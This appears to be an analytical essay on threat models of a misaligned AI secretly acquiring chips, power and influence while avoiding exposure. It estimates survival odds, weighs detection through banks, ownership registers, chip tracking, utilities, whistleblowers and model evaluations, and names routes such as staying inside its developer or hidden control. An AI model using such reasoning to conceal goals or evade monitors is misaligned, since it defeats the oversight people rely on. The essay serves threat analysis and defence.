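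That is reassuring about the average operation, but the best-hidden ones matter more here. Suppose half of all secret operations face an exposure rate of 5% a year and the other half 25%. The average rate is 15%, yet 34% of the operations last ten years, compared with 22% if all of them faced 15%. After fifty years, 4% survive instead of about one in two thousand, and nearly all the survivors come from the well-hidden half. A capable AI would try to be in that half, and records of people who got caught are weak evidence of how low its rate could be.

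The share of cases that nobody finds is also hard to estimate. For cartels, Harrington and Wei conclude that it could be almost none or almost all. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. The scandal at the energy company Enron, whose accounts Andersen audited, destroyed the firm in the early 2000s. About a fifth of large US public companies had been Andersen clients and suddenly had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) searched their accounts for similar fraud.

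The researchers counted only frauds that began before this scrutiny. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and found support for this in earlier studies. If so, comparing how much fraud came to light in the two groups shows how much normally stays hidden. Their best estimate is that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval: 24 to 45%). The true share is probably lower, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. They use "fraud" broadly, since companies usually settle such cases before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

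Suppose, as an illustration, that a third of cartels are discovered and the rest end undetected. The rate of discovery would then be about 6% a year. At that rate, a secret operation that could end only by being discovered would have a 55% chance of lasting ten years and a 5% chance of lasting fifty.

### Linked leaks and ignored warnings

The formula treats each person's decision to talk as independent of everyone else's. In practice, one confession often leads to others because accomplices race to make a deal with prosecutors. This has little effect on when a secret first comes out, but it makes the leak harder to contain. The same events can also affect everyone's loyalty at once. A group's members may all stay silent for years while their pay arrives on time and nobody is under investigation, but several may talk in the same week if the money stops. An AI's accomplices could therefore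 have a very low p for a long time and then a very high one, a change that would not be apparent from an average.

A leak also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran an investment fraud for at least sixteen years by paying existing clients with new clients' money. The analyst Harry Markopolos began warning the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about him in 2000, and in 2005 sent it a long list of reasons to think the business was a fraud. The SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. SEC staff examined or investigated Madoff's firm several times, but never checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he reported. The fraud ended in December 2008 because clients caught up in the financial crisis asked for more money than he had, and he confessed to his sons.

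Exposure ends the concealment only if people act on the warning, so the yearly risk of it ending is the exposure rate multiplied by the chance that a warning leads to action. If the exposure rate is 15% a year and one warning in four leads to action, the chance of the concealment lasting ten years is 69%, compared with 22% if every warning does. Madoff's clients had steady returns and little wish to doubt them, and people who profit from an AI would have a similar reason to dismiss warnings about it.

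How long concealment lasts also depends on who is in a position to expose it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators did more to expose them than investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward, and most of an AI's unwitting suppliers would have neither.

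### Copies of an AI as people in the know

Copies of the AI would also know the secret, and there could be a great many of them. If each of 100,000 copies were as likely to reveal it as an NSA employee in Grimes's model, about 1 in 240,000 per year, the copies alone would create a yearly exposure rate of 41% and a median time to exposure of less than two years.

Multiplying like this is probably wrong for copies, though. They have the same training and goals, and none of them will leak because of a marriage or a grudge. If one copy keeps the secret in a given situation, the others probably will too. By the same reasoning, a question that leads one copy to reveal its aims might work on all of them. The risk from 100,000 copies is therefore more like that of one person whom investigators can interview 100,000 times.

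Investigators can also examine a copy of an AI in ways they can't examine a person. They can put it in the same situation repeatedly with small changes, study its internal activity while it answers, and then start again with a copy that remembers none of this. For an AI inside its developer, the copies add little to pN but give the company's researchers a way to raise h. An AI that runs on servers its intermediaries control avoids these tests until somebody seizes a copy.

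### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty. For an even chance of staying hidden that long, an AI that started today would need an exposure rate below 6.9% a year on Cotra's forecast and below 1.4% on Lee's. If outsiders posed no risk at all, this is how many people could know:

| Yearly chance that each person talks | Ten years | Fifty years |
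|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 1 |
| 0.025% (Grimes, FBI) | About 280 | About 57 |
| 0.0004% (Grimes, PRISM) | About 17,000 | About 3,400 |

The uncertainty about p (the rows) changes the answer by a factor of more than two thousand, far more than the factor of five from the disagreement between Cotra and Lee (the columns).

Lee's fifty years is a median, however, so self-sufficiency could arrive sooner. At an exposure rate of 15%, the AI has almost no chance of staying hidden for fifty years, but Lee gives a chance of just under 10% that self-sufficiency arrives within twenty. If that chance is 10%, spread evenly over the twenty years, and another 40% is spread over the following thirty, the AI's overall chance of reaching self-sufficiency undetected is nearly 4%, almost all of it from the possibility that self-sufficiency arrives within the first twenty years.

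An AI that buys through intermediaries has the worst prospects, because it needs accomplices and also has to satisfy banks, chip sellers and power companies. If ten accomplices each expose it at a rate of 1% a year and outsiders discover it at a rate of 15% a year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years is 8%. With five accomplices and an outside discovery rate of 5% a year, the chance is 37%, but such a small operation might not be able to buy much.

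An AI that stays inside its developer can reduce N to zero, because nobody has to know its goals for the chips and electricity to keep coming. Suppliers and banks can't expose it, since everything they know about the customer is true. Almost all of h then comes from the people who study the AI, and evidence from cartels and frauds doesn't show how large that part is. It may be substantial, because developers keep replacing their models and each new model gives researchers another chance to look. Suppose a company trains three models a year and its tests have only a 5% chance of revealing hidden goals in each. If each round of testing is independent of the others, the goals have a 21% chance of going unnoticed in all thirty models over ten years. If researchers repeat a test that the AI already knows how to pass, the later rounds add very little to the chance of detection.

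An AI in hidden control could have the lowest exposure rate of all. N can still be zero if the officials who carry out its decisions believe the decisions are their own, and h falls because the AI has influence over the people who would investigate. But the AI has to reach that position first, most plausibly from inside its developer, and the risk it runs during that time adds to the risk it runs later. Suppose it spends three years inside its developer at an exposure rate of 15% a year, then seven years in hidden control at 2% a year. It has a 55% chance of staying hidden for all ten years, and about three quarters of the total risk falls in the first three, when people can still examine the AI and act on what they find.

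## What would expose it

An exposure rate adds up the chances of many separate discoveries. A bank might question a payment, an inspector might find servers missing, or an employee might talk. How much each adds to the rate depends on who is checking and how many innocent customers resemble the guilty one.

### Money and owners

A front company's bank might notice payments that don't fit what the company has said about itself, such as a new firm with hardly any staff paying tens of millions of dollars for servers. An auditor would also see the accounts if the law or a lender required an audit. But auditors mainly check that accounts are accurate, and a front company that really bought the servers could have accurate accounts.

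Banks have to report suspicious customers to the authorities, but US financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year, far more than investigators can follow up. Suppose one business in 100,000 is a front for a hidden AI, and a bank's checks flag 90% of these fronts and 1% of honest businesses. The bank would then raise more than a thousand false alarms for every front it caught. Many would concern ordinary start-ups spending their investors' money on servers.

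Registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, could help investigators see that one person controls several buyers that seem unrelated. No register would list an AI as the owner. A willing collaborator might be the legal owner, in which case the entry would be correct, but it would still give investigators someone to question.

The United States has nearly abandoned its register of company owners. A 2021 law required about 32 million companies to report their owners, but an interim rule in March 2025 exempted every domestic company, leaving only about 20,000 foreign ones, according to Mondaq's *The Final Chapter*. In August 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury office that fights financial crime, made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information it already held on Americans. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account,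 although FinCEN has to revise that rule too. The best record of who owns a front company formed in the United States is therefore probably in a bank's files.

The European Union opened its registers of companies' beneficial owners to everyone in 2018. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) describes how campaigners used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficial owner of a large agricultural company. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its register, the number of companies registered there fell for the first time in the country's history. But in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that unrestricted public access violated owners' privacy, and at least eight countries immediately closed their registers to the public, including journalists. In September 2026 the court used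 similar reasoning against open access to Latvian shareholder data, according to Mondaq's *CJEU Judgment In The Jautiva Case*, so the registers are unlikely to reopen to everyone.

The newer EU rules, summarised in Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*, open beneficial ownership registers to authorities, to firms such as banks that have to check their customers, and to anyone with a "legitimate interest" in preventing money laundering. The rules presume that journalists and academics working on the subject, and people who may do business with the company, have such an interest. A server reseller or a data centre's landlord could therefore look up a new customer.

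Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. In September the European Commission began proceedings against 18 of the 27 for not confirming that they had. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria of those 18 had brought new access rules into force by late November. Some of the others, including France and Luxembourg, already offered similar access.

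### Chips

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and US officials can visit the buyer later to check that the chips are still there. A missing chip is a much clearer warning than an odd payment. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces these rules, has very few people for the job, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. By the time an inspector arrives, the shell company that bought the chips may have disappeared. Dummy servers can also fool inspectors, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

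Location verification would let an inspector check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. In the version Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, allowing for the trip in both directions. A congested network can make a chip look further away than it is but not closer, so false alarms would come mostly from honest owners with slow connections.

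Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software runs on a customer's servers and reports to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, customers use it to show inspectors that they are following the rules, and it is neither a GPS tracker nor a remote off switch. In early November, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reported that Nvidia now required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to be official partners, though they did not have to share locations with Nvidia or the US government by default. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

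Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers a little over 100,000 processors, and the company has not said what happens to a customer that refuses it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A single one-gigawatt data centre can hold several times that many processors, so the tool covers only a small part of the world's AI chips.

US law may soon go further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed a House committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. News reports disagreed about what that version required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* described mandatory location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described the bill as not forcing companies to add tracking technology. By early December, congressional leaders had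 agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The version in the defence bill would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

All these measures are meant to keep chips away from China, so they would catch a hidden AI only by luck. Its intermediaries could buy chips in a country where that is legal and run them at the address on the invoice. The chips would pass every location check, because these checks show where a chip is and not who is using it. A US rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips is more relevant, since cloud companies must know who is renting from them to comply. But they have to look for restricted Chinese firms, so a front company with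 no link to China would pass.

A full inventory of chips would still be useful once somebody had become suspicious. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should reliably track high-end AI chips, much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, inventories and locations. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips sold with the number that owners can show them. But even small errors would leave many chips unaccounted for. If the inventory covered five million chips and owners could not account for 1% of them because of breakages and poor records, 50,000 chips would be missing, enough to run a sizeable AI operation.

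### Power and buildings

Fifty thousand chips are easier to find once they are running, because with their servers and cooling they would use about 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. Utilities already look for unusual consumption because people steal electricity or run illegal cryptocurrency mines. But a hidden AI's intermediaries would probably say openly that they were running a data centre, and their power use would be consistent with that.

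Satellites can show a large site while it is still under construction. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of the biggest AI data centres from permits, company announcements and satellite images, in which analysts can count the cooling equipment. The images are good evidence of how much computing power exists, but they reveal little about what it is for, and none of these sources shows who rents the servers.

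Outsiders sometimes catch a data centre using more equipment than its owner has declared. In 2025 an environmental group, the Southern Environmental Law Center, commissioned aerial photographs that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. The company had applied for permits for only 15. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running, but thermal images then showed heat coming from 33. The group was looking because people nearby were worried about air pollution. The county later approved 15 turbines.

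At the end of 2026, power companies and satellites are good at detecting large sites but poor at detecting small ones. A one-megawatt site with about 700 accelerators uses no more power than many factories.

### People who might report it

An employee of a front company might notice that nobody has ever met the owner, or that instructions arrive at all hours and never vary in style. A supplier might wonder why a property firm needs liquid cooling. But many honest businesses have remote bosses and trade secrets, so most people who noticed such things would reasonably think little of them. In the known cases of hidden buyers, informants and journalists did far more to expose the buyers than suspicious sellers did.

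Legal protection for people who speak up depends on where they live and what they report. A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, including those on money laundering. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The state's emergency services office must also give the public a way to report serious AI safety incidents.

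A bill before Congress would add a financial reward for reporting chip smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House. People whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. Employers could not dismiss or harass people for reporting, and officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. For a penalty as large as the one against Applied Materials, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million, far more than the less than $180,000 that Christina Chapman charged North Korean programmers for keeping their laptops.

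Rewards on that scale could greatly raise the chance that an accomplice talks. But they are paid from fines for breaking export rules, and intermediaries who bought chips legally at home would not have broken those rules. An accountant who discovered that an AI was giving the orders might therefore have no claim to a reward, and might also struggle to find an official who took the story seriously.

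### The whole economy

If an AI took a large part of an economy's output for its own purposes, public national statistics might eventually show it. Production would rise while household consumption lagged, and investment would go into projects with no identifiable customer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that US consumer spending has been fairly stable at around 70% of GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

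These shares are too coarse to detect anything small. One per cent of US GDP is more than $300 billion, enough to pay for at least six one-gigawatt data centres a year, and consumption can move by that much for ordinary reasons. Low consumption doesn't prove that anything is wrong, either. Chinese households have for years consumed only about 40% of the country's output, mostly because the country invests so much. A boom in honest AI companies would also raise investment long before it produced anything for households. And because output grows, an AI could take much of the growth without leaving anyone poorer than before.

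Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which this would be harder still to notice. As in Critch's production web, no AI has to scheme, because competition pushes companies to hand work and decisions to AI systems. Economies have served people fairly well so far because they have depended on people as workers and customers, and that dependence fades. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep getting richer through shares or government payments while labour's share of income falls towards zero. GDP grows quickly and almost everyone seems to be prospering, but more and more of the economy serves the AI systems' own operations. A misaligned AI could take what it needed from such an economy, and its share would look like part of the general growth.

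One reply is that people measure wages, prices and ownership as well as GDP, and a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 40% would be very hard to miss. In the harsher outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so rents and electricity bills would rise faster than incomes. People know what they pay in rent, so even a government under an AI's influence would find it hard to hide this.

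The reply is a good answer to the claim that the change would be invisible, but the change might show up late in the figures. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues show, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so someone watching wages would feel reassured for most of that time. Ownership is also a weak guide, because people could still own every company on paper after they had stopped making its decisions, and that would be enough for an AI in hidden control.

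Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would see what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of their money influencing politics and public opinion, which would make it harder to change course even if people had good statistics.

### When every order is genuine

None of these checks would find a misaligned AI that stays with its developer, because nothing in its supply chain is false. Finding it would require examining the AI itself.

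The developer's own staff have the best access to the model. Before releasing a model, the leading companies test whether it deceives its users, sabotages work or tries to avoid supervision, and they publish many of the results. They also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and monitor what AI agents do inside the company, although there is so much to review that other AI models have to do most of it. Some researchers study a model's internal activity for signs of goals that don't appear in its output.

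Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models, usually for a short time and with less access than employees have. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its operations, and OpenAI promised to do the same. It is too early to judge how well these evaluators can do their work. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine some models before release, largely because the companies let them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model.

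Exposing a misaligned AI seems to depend heavily on how much access evaluators get. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the systems that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. The result is more encouraging for evaluators inside a company than for those who test from outside. But the researchers planted the goal themselves, and the model was much less capable than an AI that could plan for years.

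Tests also raise false alarms. A model may lie in an artificial scenario because its instructions push it that way, or because it treats the whole thing as fiction. Suppose that one new model in ten has dangerous hidden goals, and that a test raises the alarm for half of those models and for a tenth of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%

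An alarm would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 36%, so a manager who dismissed it would still be right nearly two times in three. If the model passed, the chance would fall only to about 6%. A second alarm from a completely separate kind of test would raise the chance from 36% to about 74%.

Another weakness of outside testing is that much of it takes place shortly before a model goes on sale, when the developer may already have used the model for months in its own research. An AI that wanted to influence its successors could do so during those months, when only the developer's staff could examine it.

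### Discovery, belief and response

Chip smuggling shows how long people can take to believe the first signs that something is wrong, and then to respond. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Transformer contrasts this with reports that vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling restricted Nvidia chips, and that chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. At the time, Nvidia and other companies called location tracking untested and perhaps not feasible. By the end of 2026 Nvidia was requiring many of its customers to use it.

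The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, also moved slowly. By early November 2026, American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating it for more than a year over Nvidia chips, according to Infobae. Megaspeed denied any wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had counted every one of its processors. *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* (박, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department put the company on its export-control list on 23 November. Authorities have good reason to take their time over such decisions, since they could ruin an innocent company, but an AI close to self-sufficiency could make good use of an extra year.

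Once the authorities believed that a front company was serving an AI, they could get its bank to freeze its account and its cloud company to switch off its servers, and few other people would lose anything. But a developer that believed its own AI was misaligned would have to stop using its main product, and perhaps cut off hospitals, banks and government offices that depended on it. Its evidence might be no more than a worrying pattern in test results, which people who profit from the AI would have a motive to doubt.

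The developer could also make matters worse by retraining the model until the alarm stopped. This might remove the dangerous goal, or only the sign that revealed it. Outside evaluators could object, but they cannot switch a model off, and they can publish their concerns only as far as their agreements with the company allow.

A developer could decide before testing which results would make it stop using a model, and give outsiders the right to publish those results. That would make an alarm harder to explain away later, but it would also be expensive. With the numbers in the example, for every ten dangerous models, a company that stopped at the first alarm would shelve five and let five pass, and it would also shelve nine harmless models.
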